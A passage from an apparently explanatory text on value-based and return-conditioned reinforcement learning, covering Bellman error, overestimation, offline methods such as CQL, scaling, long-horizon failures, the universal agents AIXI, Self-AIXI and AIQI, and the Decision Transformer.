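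That range assumes data on every relevant state and action. If the data are incomplete, there is no upper limit. Fujimoto and colleagues use an example with two states and zero rewards, where the data contain only the transition from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, a predictor that gives 90 to the first state and 100 to the second has no Bellman error on these data, because 0.9 × 100 = 90, but the true values are both 0. Multiplying both predictions by a thousand would leave the Bellman error at 0.

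To test whether this matters with real networks, they trained an expert policy for each of five simulated robots and then tried to predict each policy's values. They compared Bellman residual minimisation with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which holds the target fixed during each regression, as DQN does. The data came either from the expert or from noisier versions of it. The results below are for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the average true value.

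| Data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise level 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation had a much smaller Bellman error than fitted Q-evaluation but twice the value error. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted values better on every noisy dataset for all five robots. Another well-known flaw of residual minimisation cannot explain these results, because it arises in random environments and the simulators were deterministic. In a random environment, a squared error computed from one sampled next state also includes the variance of the target, so training distorts the values to reduce that variance.

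Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error on data from the policy under study, but only among networks trained by the same algorithm. The Bellman error can therefore serve as a training objective in that setting, even though it cannot rank predictors from different algorithms. The loss used in fitted Q-evaluation is no better at measuring accuracy. Fitted Q-evaluation helps because it repeatedly fits fixed targets, and only if the network generalises well enough during training to give reasonable targets for actions missing from the data.

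These experiments concern prediction alone. As with the commuter's overrated bus, a large value error need not change the greedy choice.

### Overestimation

Taking the maximum in the Q-learning target can overestimate the value of the best action, even when each prediction is right on average. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the network's predictions for them contain independent noise from a standard normal distribution. The largest prediction is about 1.54 on average, because taking the maximum favours actions whose noise happens to be positive. The average would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

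Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. If every state has ten such actions, γ is 0.9 and each round of training adds fresh noise of the same size, the average bias b in the predictions satisfies b = 0.9(b + 1.54). It settles at almost 14, even though each round's noise averages zero for every action. A uniform bias would not change the greedy choice, but in practice the noise differs between states, so the learner comes to favour actions that lead to states with uncertain values.

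Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) separates choosing an action from valuing it. The learner keeps two predictors with different errors, Q₁ and Q₂. For an update to Q₁, the target becomes

r + γQ₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

In the ten-action example, the noise in Q₁ determines which action is chosen, but the independent noise in Q₂ still averages 0 for that action, so the bias disappears. The two predictors swap roles at random so that both keep learning.

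When the actions have different true values, the method can underestimate the maximum. If Q₁ sometimes ranks the commuter's tram above her bus, the average target lies between the tram's 9 minutes and the bus's 10, which is the true maximum. The version for deep networks, by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), uses the main network to choose the action and the target network to estimate its value. This adds almost no computation, but the target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors, so some overestimation remains. Later methods such as TD3 (2018) train two networks and use the smaller of their predictions, which protects against overestimation but biases the estimates downward.

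### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that acts in the world can discover that it has overrated an action, because it will take the action and see the result. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of records, so an overrated action that is absent from them stays overrated.

In the earlier problem with states A and B, "take" is worth 1, "wait" followed by "collect" is worth 1.8, and "leave" in B is worth 0. The records contain many trips of the first two kinds, but no traveller ever chose "leave". If the network happens to predict 5 for "leave", the maximum in B is 5 instead of 2, and the target for "wait" is 4.5. Once the network predicts 4.5 for "wait", 2 for "collect" and 1 for "take", it has no temporal-difference error on any recorded transition. The greedy agent waits, leaves and earns 0, less than any traveller in the records.

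This is Fujimoto and colleagues' zero-error construction with a choice of actions added, and the value error now reduces the reward. Taking the maximum over actions also makes such cases likely. If a state has one recorded action and nine unrecorded ones, the network can overestimate any of the nine, and the greedy choice selects the largest overestimate.

*Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual loss. For a recorded action a in state s, the penalty is a chosen constant times

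log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Its first term behaves like a smooth maximum, so training lowers whichever predictions are highest and raises the prediction for the recorded action. In state B, the penalty is log(e² + e⁵) − 2, or about 3.05. Its gradient pushes "leave" down and "collect" up with equal strength. The observed reward of 2 holds "collect" near its true value, but no data support the 5 for "leave", which keeps falling. Once it is below 2, the greedy agent collects.

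The CQL penalty is also the loss of a model that predicts the recorded action. If the network turned its values into probabilities in proportion to exp Q, it would give "collect" a probability of 0.047, and the negative logarithm of 0.047 is 3.05, the same as the penalty. Farebrother and colleagues point out that when they applied a penalty of this type to a language model playing Wordle, it was the standard loss for predicting the next token. So the remedy for an unreliable value predictor is partly to train it to predict behaviour as well. The drawback is caution about every unrecorded action, including any better than those in the records.

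Other offline methods restrict which actions the maximum covers. Implicit Q-learning, for example, estimates the best value among actions that occur in the data and never evaluates the network on any others.

### Classification in place of regression

Value networks have usually learned by minimising squared error. Farebrother and colleagues kept the bootstrapped targets but replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network output a probability for each bin. The predicted value is the mean of this distribution. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predicted distribution and one built around the target.

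They tried several ways to build that distribution. The two-hot method splits the probability between the two bins nearest the target to preserve the mean. If the bins are centred on whole numbers, a target of 1.8 becomes a probability of 0.2 on 1 and 0.8 on 2. HL-Gauss spreads the probability over about six neighbouring bins in the shape of a normal curve. C51 models the distribution of the return itself.

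HL-Gauss gave the best results. In DQN training on 60 Atari games, it beat both squared error and C51. In offline training with CQL on a tenth of a stored Atari dataset, networks trained with squared error got worse with more training, while those trained with HL-Gauss or C51 generally stayed stable. When one network learned 40 games from recorded play, results with squared error stopped improving beyond a medium-sized network, but results with HL-Gauss kept improving up to the largest, which had 80 million weights. HL-Gauss scored about 45% above the best earlier result for that task. On simulated robot grasping, its peak performance was 67% higher than with squared error. It also helps networks that learn the values of chess moves from a chess engine.

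To find the cause, Farebrother and colleagues gave the network a probability output but trained it on squared error. This brought no gain, so the benefit comes from the loss. One likely explanation is that the loss copes better with noisy targets. When they added random noise to the recorded rewards, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. They also compared Atari games with and without a random element that sometimes repeats the previous action. In the text, they report that HL-Gauss had an advantage only with the randomness, but the figure's caption has the opposite. The text fits better with their main Atari results, which came from the random version.

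Changing the loss makes the network better at fitting its targets. The targets still come from the network's own predictions for later states, so any bias in those predictions remains.

### Predictable scaling

In language modelling, researchers can forecast from small training runs how well a larger model will do. Value-based reinforcement learning had a reputation for being too erratic for such forecasts. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, disputed this with three algorithms on simulated control tasks. Their central quantity is the *updates-to-data ratio* σ, the number of training updates per new step of experience. The amount of data needed to reach a given return closely followed

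D ≈ D_min + (β/σ)ᵅ

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to each case. More updates reduce the need for data, but never below D_min, and they cost more computation. Curves fitted to cheap runs predicted the requirements of more expensive ones. This worked only with a suitable batch size, the number of transitions averaged in each update, and a suitable learning rate. Both had to fall as σ rose.

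Rybkin and colleagues held network size constant, but *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) varied it. Larger batches reduced the temporal-difference error on training data for every network, but increased the error on held-out transitions for small networks. This effect has no counterpart in ordinary regression, where such a pattern would suggest that the model had memorised its training data. Memorisation is an unlikely cause here because larger networks, which can memorise more, had lower error on both training and held-out data.

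Fu and colleagues traced the problem to the targets. A small network cannot adjust its prediction for one state without changing its predictions for others, so fitting the current targets closely makes the next ones worse. To check this, they trained a second network to reproduce the first network's targets without influencing them. Even a much larger second network had a high held-out error when a small network had produced the targets, while a small second network could match a large network's targets quite well. Thus a capable model trained by plain regression inherits the faults of whatever produced its targets.

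Forecasts also depend on the task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) successfully extrapolated the performance of an actor-critic method, which adjusts its policy directly with the help of a value predictor, to a hundred times more computation. Average return did not extrapolate well, so they needed a rating computed from comparisons between agents. In one of their two games, the best network size did not always rise with computation, and they argue that scaling laws need not exist for arbitrary environments. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) adds that the ranking of algorithms when data are scarce does not reliably predict their ranking when data are plentiful.

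### Long horizons

An algorithm can progress predictably towards a return within its reach and still fail on harder tasks. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park distinguishes solving more tasks from solving longer ones. He claims that current Q-learning does not readily scale to problems of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He argues that this is because every target contains the bias of a later prediction, and these biases accumulate over the steps. The target in next-word prediction is the word that came next, so it has no such bias. Park also notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in board games and language models, did not rely on one-step Q-learning. He calls this evidence anecdotal and remains optimistic that a better algorithm exists.

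The arithmetic supports his concern. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a chain of states with a known final value and no discount, the value error at any state equals the sum of the Bellman errors from there to the end. Suppose the chain has 4,096 steps and each Bellman error is 0.01 in size. If the signs are random and independent, the typical value error at the start is 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. If the signs all agree, it is about 41. The training loss is 0.0001 in both cases, and overestimation tends to make the signs agree.

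In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using a task called a *combination lock*. The agent must choose the correct action of two in each of a series of states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. It receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, they compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets add up 64 observed rewards before using a prediction. The two versions had similar temporal-difference errors, but ordinary DQN's value errors were much larger and grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Changing the network size, the learning rate or the refresh rate of the target network helped little or not at all.

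Choosing actions greedily is difficult in the lock. A mistake sends the agent back to the start, so it loses only one step in the first state but thousands near the end. The correct action's advantage is therefore smallest at the start, where the accumulated errors are largest.

Park and colleagues also tested four standard offline methods on four difficult tasks with simulated robots, including moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount, and checked that the data covered the necessary behaviour. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Using networks with up to 591 million weights improved the results somewhat, but the methods still did not master the tasks.

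Accumulated value bias cannot explain all of these failures, because one of the four methods, behaviour cloning, learns no values and also failed with the cubes. Park and colleagues suggest that the policy itself may also be hard to learn, even from perfect values, because the best action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way. Splitting the policy into two levels, one to propose an intermediate goal and one to reach it, made behaviour cloning succeed on part of the cube task without any reinforcement learning. On other tasks, 64-step targets or similar ones helped more than splitting the policy.

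Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines the two changes. One predictor generates intermediate goals like those in the data, a second estimates the value of each by the on-policy SARSA rule, and a third predicts the actions that lead to the chosen goal. SHARSA maximises only when it selects the highest-valued goal from a sample. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though they did not master them all. Park and colleagues acknowledge that using two levels reduces the accumulation of errors but does not eliminate it.

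Longer targets include the rewards that followed from the recorded actions, so a poor choice in B lowers the estimate for "wait", as it did under regression on whole returns. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by treating a recorded sequence as a lower limit. If some traveller waited and collected 2, the optimal value of "wait" should be at least 1.8, so training adds a penalty when the prediction is lower. A poor sequence gives a low limit and does no harm. They add a matching penalty for later predictions that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones. On simulated robot tasks, the method consistently outperformed both one-step and multi-step targets at a similar running time. But the limits are guaranteed only on average. In a random environment, the return from a single lucky trip can exceed the true value, and the penalty then pushes the prediction too high.

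Xu and colleagues instead let the length of the target vary. Their method follows the record for another step only if the network's value for the recorded action is at least as high as its value for the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise it uses the network's prediction at that point. In a combination lock with known values, this method had the lowest value error across the horizons tested. It also outperformed Abraham and colleagues' method on long robot tasks when both trained on the same number of targets. Most of its targets covered only one or a few steps, so the gain came from choosing which ones to extend. That choice relies on the network's own values, which are least reliable early in training.

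A fixed shorter horizon can also remove information that later training cannot restore. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of a fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in a simple deterministic problem with unlimited data. Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, proposes an alternative that splits a long trajectory in two, values each half and combines the results. Twelve rounds of halving reduce 4,096 steps to single steps, so errors can build up over far fewer stages than in a chain of 4,096 one-step predictions.

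## AIQI, an agent that acts by predicting its own returns

Every failure of neural Q-learning described so far involves faulty targets or a network that fits its targets imperfectly. Experiments with such networks cannot settle whether prediction would be enough if the predictor were ideal. Researchers study that question in the theory of *universal artificial intelligence*, which allows the predictor unlimited computation. The theory also drops the Markov assumption, so the next observation and reward may depend on the whole *history* of past actions, observations and rewards. The history grows at every step and never repeats within a lifetime, so a table with an entry for each history would not help even an agent with infinite memory.

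### AIXI, which predicts the environment and plans

The standard ideal agent in this theory is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) constructs from two parts. The first predicts the environment by Bayesian induction. It gives every program that might be producing the observations and rewards a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then discards programs whose output disagrees with the history. The remaining weights give probabilities for what will follow any action.

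The second part is planning. In the one-line formula of Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the action in cycle k is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each maximum is over an action, and the sum after it is over the observations and rewards that could follow. These alternate until cycle m, when the agent's life ends. The final sum is over every program q, of length ℓ(q) bits, that reproduces the history and the imagined future. With two actions and two possible responses from the environment at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 4¹⁰ futures, about a million.

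AIXI is a reward maximiser that uses prediction only to model the world. No computer can run it, though a program can output guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action. Nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs of length at most l and running time at most t, but it still needs computation of order t × 2ˡ.

### Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions

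*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaced the planning with more prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a Bayesian mixture of possible environments and a second mixture of possible policies, which learns from the agent's own past actions. To value an action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected return from taking it now and then behaving as the second mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest value, so it maximises over a single action instead of a whole plan. The second mixture then learns from that choice, and its next prediction includes the improvement.

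Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". The assumption limits how far the agent may fall short of the best policy after actions it would not normally take. On average, the shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's own next action. They conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases.

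In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, an agent on an island can stay, or jump into the water and then either swim to a better island or sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the better island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives a 40% chance that it will swim once in the water, jumping is worth 0.4, so the agent stays. It would in fact swim, because swimming is the better choice once in the water, but since it never jumps, it never gets the data that would correct the 40% estimate. AIXI would plan the jump and the swim together and value the jump at 1. Wyeth reads the assumption as already giving the agent the knowledge that it will swim. He offered a theorem to replace the proof, then marked that theorem as broken.

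Wyeth illustrates a weakness of planning with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep entering those rooms with a plan to behave properly. An agent that predicts its actions from its record can learn that entering goes badly.

### How AIQI chooses an action

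In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the model of the environment as well. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only the return it will collect after each available action, and never predicts observations.

The return covers a fixed number of steps H, the horizon:

R = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the return R in the same range. AIQI rounds R down to a multiple of 1/M. For example, with γ = 0.5, H = 3 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, R is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which becomes 0.6 if M is 10. After rounding, only M returns are possible, so predicting a return is like predicting the next letter in an alphabet of M letters.

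To learn this, the predictor needs a record that pairs past actions with the returns they produced. A record with a return at every step would have gaps just before the return that the agent wants to predict, because the latest returns depend on rewards that have not arrived yet. At step 21, with H = 3, the return for step 20 still lacks the rewards of steps 21 and 22, and the return for step 19 lacks the reward of step 21.

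AIQI therefore inserts a return only once every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 5, the record for step 21 contains the returns for steps 1, 6, 11 and 16, which are all complete. At step 22 the agent switches to a separate predictor, trained on a record that contains the returns for steps 2, 7, 12 and 17. The agent cycles through N predictors in this way.

Each of them is a Bayesian mixture of many candidate predictors. When a return becomes known, AIQI multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to that return, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if there are only two candidates, with equal weights, and they assigned the observed return probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

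The mixture gives a probability ψ(z | h, a) to each possible return z after history h and action a. AIQI uses only the average,

Q̂(h, a) = Σ z ψ(z | h, a)

and takes the action with the highest Q̂ except when it explores at random, as an ε-greedy learner does. Kim and Lee write the exploration rate as τ and keep ε for the loss they are willing to tolerate.

The targets are observed returns, so AIQI does no bootstrapping and, unlike Q-learning, maximises only when it chooses an action. Its predictions therefore depend on how it will behave over the rest of the horizon. For example, while it still leaves B half the time, it will undervalue waiting. As its later choices improve, the returns in its record rise, and its predictions rise too.

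### The main theorem

For any tolerance ε above 0, Kim and Lee prove that suitable settings make AIQI *strong asymptotically ε-optimal*. In symbols,

lim sup [V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)] ≤ ε, with probability 1

as t grows without limit. Here V(hₜ) is AIQI's expected return from history hₜ onward, and V\*(hₜ) is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve from there. In the long run, then, the gap between them stays within ε or arbitrarily close to it. The theorem requires the predictors to include the right candidate, a condition discussed below, and it restricts four settings. The last two columns give the values for a tolerance of 0.1.

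| Setting | Condition | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | At most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Number of return levels M | At least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Horizon H | Later rewards add at most ε(1 − γ)/10 to the return | 66 | 917 |
| Spacing N | At least H + log(ε/5)/log γ | 104 | 1,307 |

AIXI does not have this property. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can be strong asymptotically ε-optimal for ε below 1/4. AIXI's standard is the highest return averaged over all the environments it considers possible, and by that standard it may be right never to test an unlikely option. AIQI keeps testing, which permanently lowers its reward by a small amount. Kim and Lee show that AIQI also comes within ε of AIXI's standard in the long run.

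### Why the gap closes

The proof first assumes that the mixture includes the candidate that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, with starting weight w. The mixture's probability for any sequence of returns is then at least w times the true probability. By a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities along the history that AIQI produces.

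The rest of the proof also needs accurate predictions in futures that AIQI would rarely produce, because the best policy might lead to them. Exploration provides these predictions. AIQI takes each of its |A| actions with probability at least τ/|A|, so it follows any given plan of k actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)ᵏ. An error that is small on average over AIQI's own futures can therefore be at most (|A|/τ)ᵏ times larger along that plan. To cover a decision k steps ahead, the proof also needs a record whose returns are already complete now. The spacing N allows this only for k up to N − H, so if N were equal to H, the proof would cover only the present decision.

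The *one-step gap* is the difference between the best action value and the value AIQI actually gets, assuming AIQI's own behaviour afterwards. A greedy choice loses at most twice the value error, as in the example of the bus and the tram, and exploration adds at most 2τ. Rounding and the limited horizon keep the value error from falling to zero, but their effects are small under the theorem's conditions.

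A policy that makes nearly the best choice at each step, given its own later behaviour, could still be far from optimal if its later behaviour were poor. Kim and Lee rule this out by relating the whole gap D = V\* − V to the one-step gap g:

D(now) ≤ γ D(next) + g(now)

D(next) is the average gap one step after taking the action whose value under the best policy most exceeds its value under AIQI. Applying the inequality L = N − H + 1 times leaves a discounted sum of L one-step gaps, plus a remainder of at most γᴸ. The theorem's settings limit the loss from each of five sources to ε/5: the remainder, exploration, rounding, the limited horizon and residual prediction error.

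Kim and Lee use the same argument to prove that Self-AIXI with random exploration is asymptotically ε-optimal, without the "sensible off-policy" assumption. In the island example, if the choice recurs, random jumps put the agent in the water often enough for its self-model to learn that the agent swims. The value of jumping then rises above 0.5, and the agent starts to jump on purpose.

### How long "eventually" can be

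The theorem does not bound how long AIQI takes to perform well. For two actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, with the settings in the table, the proof guarantees good performance only once the predicted and true distributions over AIQI's futures differ by less than about 10⁻¹²⁹. This threshold comes from how the proof bounds errors, and a real learner might perform well much sooner. But the theorem does not guarantee that, and it does not limit how much reward AIQI loses before it performs well.

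Permanent mistakes do not count against the agent either, because the theorem compares AIQI with the best policy from the present history onward. Suppose one of two actions ends all reward forever. Even if AIQI's greedy choice always avoids that action, exploration at τ = 0.001 selects it with probability 0.0005 per step, so AIQI is more likely than not to take it within 1,400 steps. After that, no policy can earn any reward, so the gap between AIQI and the best policy is 0 and the theorem holds. Catt and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents that meet such strong standards die with certainty, and they chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI.

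### The grain of truth

The mixture must give some weight to the true probabilities, a condition on the candidates that theorists call a *grain of truth*. This condition is self-referential because AIQI predicts returns that result from its own behaviour, and that behaviour depends on the mixture and therefore on the candidates it contains.

Including every computable predictor does not solve the problem. A mixture of all of them is not computable, so an agent that consults it may behave in ways that no candidate predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a similar difficulty in a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence to predict. According to Wyeth, the variant's predictions can fail to converge if it takes certain unfortunate actions, though nobody knows whether it would choose them.

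One solution is a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. It is a hypothetical device that can answer whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. This prevents a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

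Suppose that the candidates are all the return predictors that a program can estimate with the oracle's help, and that such a program can also estimate the environment's probabilities. Programs of this kind can then estimate AIQI's policy and the true return predictor, so the mixture includes the true predictor. This requires AIQI to be able to choose at random between equally good actions. The oracle shows that the condition is consistent, but it gives no way to build the agent. Wyeth, who uses the same oracle, acknowledges that it is unrealistic.

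The condition becomes more demanding when several such agents interact, because each agent's returns also depend on the other agents' mixtures. The same self-reference arises in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), where Bayesian agents predict their own actions along with their observations. Kim and Lee prove that if every agent is an AIQI with a grain of truth, the agents' policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

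### Tests in three small games

Kim and Lee also built an approximation that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the ideal mixture with *context tree weighting*, an efficient method that averages predictions based on shorter and longer stretches of the recent past. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an established approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to predict the environment and then plans by sampling possible futures. They tested both agents on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, a simplified poker with three cards, and a 4-by-4 grid with a goal. Each agent played each game with eight random seeds.

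With limited computing time, the AIQI version had the advantage in all three games because it does not simulate futures before it acts. Kim and Lee plotted reward against wall-clock time, and the agents had different amounts of experience. The AIQI version trained for 100,000 steps, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000, with a learning period of 5,000. The comparison therefore favours AIQI on computation but does not show that it learns more from the same experience. MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally if given orders of magnitude more computation.

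The tests do not check the main theorem. Kim and Lee set N equal to H because they regard the extra spacing as a device for the proof, and context trees of limited depth are not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues had a similar result for Self-AIXI: their approximation of it beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

### Learning from another policy's record

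AIQI's theorem assumes that the agent produced its own history, but AIXI can do without this assumption. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy can become optimal throughout a class of environments by learning from another policy's history, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, which is called *self-optimising*.

The counterexample consists of repeated episodes with a reward only at the end of each. In a two-step version, playing action 1 twice earns 1, playing it first and then something else earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. The recorded policy tries every first action but, after starting with action 1, repeats it only 15% of the time. Starting with action 1 has therefore earned 0.15 on average, compared with 0.3 for any other first action.

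AIQI learns both averages correctly from this record, but it starts with an action other than 1, even though always playing action 1 would earn 1. A longer record only makes it more certain. AIXI would learn the rules of the episode from the same data and plan to play action 1 twice. Q-learning would also learn to do this if its state included the actions so far in the episode, because its target for the first action uses the best value at the second step.

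AIQI faces the loss in this theorem when it takes over from the recorded policy. If it then continues to act and explore under the main theorem's conditions, its own returns enter the record and this loss eventually disappears. An agent that has to choose from a fixed record cannot correct itself this way. It could instead use the recorded returns to predict which action goes with a high return, as the Decision Transformer does.

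## Decision Transformer, which predicts the action that goes with a high return

A *return-conditioned* predictor takes a state and a return and predicts the action that went with them in the data, whereas a value predictor takes a state and an action and predicts the return that follows. The user requests a high return, and the agent carries out the predicted action. The agent never compares the values of actions, so the only maximising step is the user's choice of a high return.

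Decision Transformer succeeds on the data that misled AIQI. In that data, playing action 1 twice earned the highest return, but the recorded policy seldom repeated it. A predictor conditioned on a return of 1 outputs action 1 both times, because every recorded episode with that return contained action 1 twice. It does better than the policy that produced its data, without bootstrapping.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

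Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed mapping rewards to actions instead of predicting rewards. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way to follow commands such as "earn this much reward in this many steps".

In the pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024), the learner makes each training example from a random step in a past episode. The input is the state at that step, the total reward from there to the end and the number of steps left. The target is the action that the agent took. If the agent earned a total reward of 3 in a 12-step episode, that episode is a correct example of how to earn 3 in 12 steps, even if the agent had been told to earn 10.

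The agent then collects new episodes under new commands. After each step, it reduces the desired return by the reward it received and the remaining time by one. It then adds the new episodes to the data and resumes training.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares the recorded trajectory to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt. The sequence is

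R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where sₜ is the state, aₜ is the action and R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T is the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted sum of rewards from step t to the end. In the problem with states A and B, the best trip becomes 2, A, wait, 2, B, collect.

The network receives the last K steps, or 3K items, and predicts aₜ from R̂ₜ, sₜ and whatever came earlier. When the actions are discrete, the training loss is

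−(1/K) Σ log π(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ, earlier items)

For discrete actions, Decision Transformer is trained with cross-entropy, the same loss used for a model that predicts the next word. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Chen and colleagues used squared error, so the ideal output is the average of the actions recorded for the same input. The reward is used only as an input. Training the network to predict states and returns as well did not improve performance.

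At the start of an episode, the user supplies a target return and the environment supplies the first state. After every action, the program reduces the target by the reward received, as in upside-down reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the predicted values of unrecorded actions, and with behaviour cloning, which predicts the recorded action without a return as input. In the Atari games, the cloning network was otherwise the same as Decision Transformer's.

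| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Simulated robots, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

A score of 100 matches a professional player in the four Atari games and an expert policy in the robot tasks. The Atari data were 1% of a DQN agent's stored experience. Each game had only three training runs, and the Breakout result had a spread of 97.5, so Decision Transformer's lead over CQL in that game is uncertain.

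The advantage was clearer when the reward came late. In a grid world with three rooms, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the last. After training on 10,000 random walks, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of trials and CQL in 13.3%. Chen and colleagues also moved all the reward in three datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, to the final step. CQL's scores, which had ranged from 48.6 to 111.0, fell to 9.0 or below, while the Decision Transformer's changed little. Each of its training examples already contains the total reward, so it doesn't have to pass value estimates back through the steps. It also doesn't need to guard against overrating actions outside the data, because it never maximises over predicted values.

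The network did well in Atari partly because it could use earlier steps. When it saw only the current step (K = 1), its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing. History matters less in other tasks. *RvS* (2021) describes a general family of such predictors, conditioned on either a goal state or an average future reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) report in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the *RvS* experiments showed a well-regularised two-layer network can outperform a transformer with a fraction of the computation.

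### A lucky gamble

Suppose the data contain two choices in equal numbers. "Safe" always pays 6. "Gamble" pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 4 on average. A value predictor would learn 6 and 4, and a greedy agent would choose "safe". If the user asks a return-conditioned predictor for 10, Bayes' rule gives

P(gamble | 10) = P(gamble) × P(10 | gamble) / P(10) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

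The agent therefore gambles every time and averages 4. The prediction is correct, since everyone who received 10 had gambled. But choosing well requires the probability that a gamble wins, which is 0.4, and the formula gives the probability that a winner gambled, which is 1. If the gamble paid off only once in a thousand tries, the formula would still give 1 and the agent would average 0.01. The data include the losing gambles, but their return is 0, so conditioning on a return of 10 excludes them.

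Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the general result of ideal training as

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

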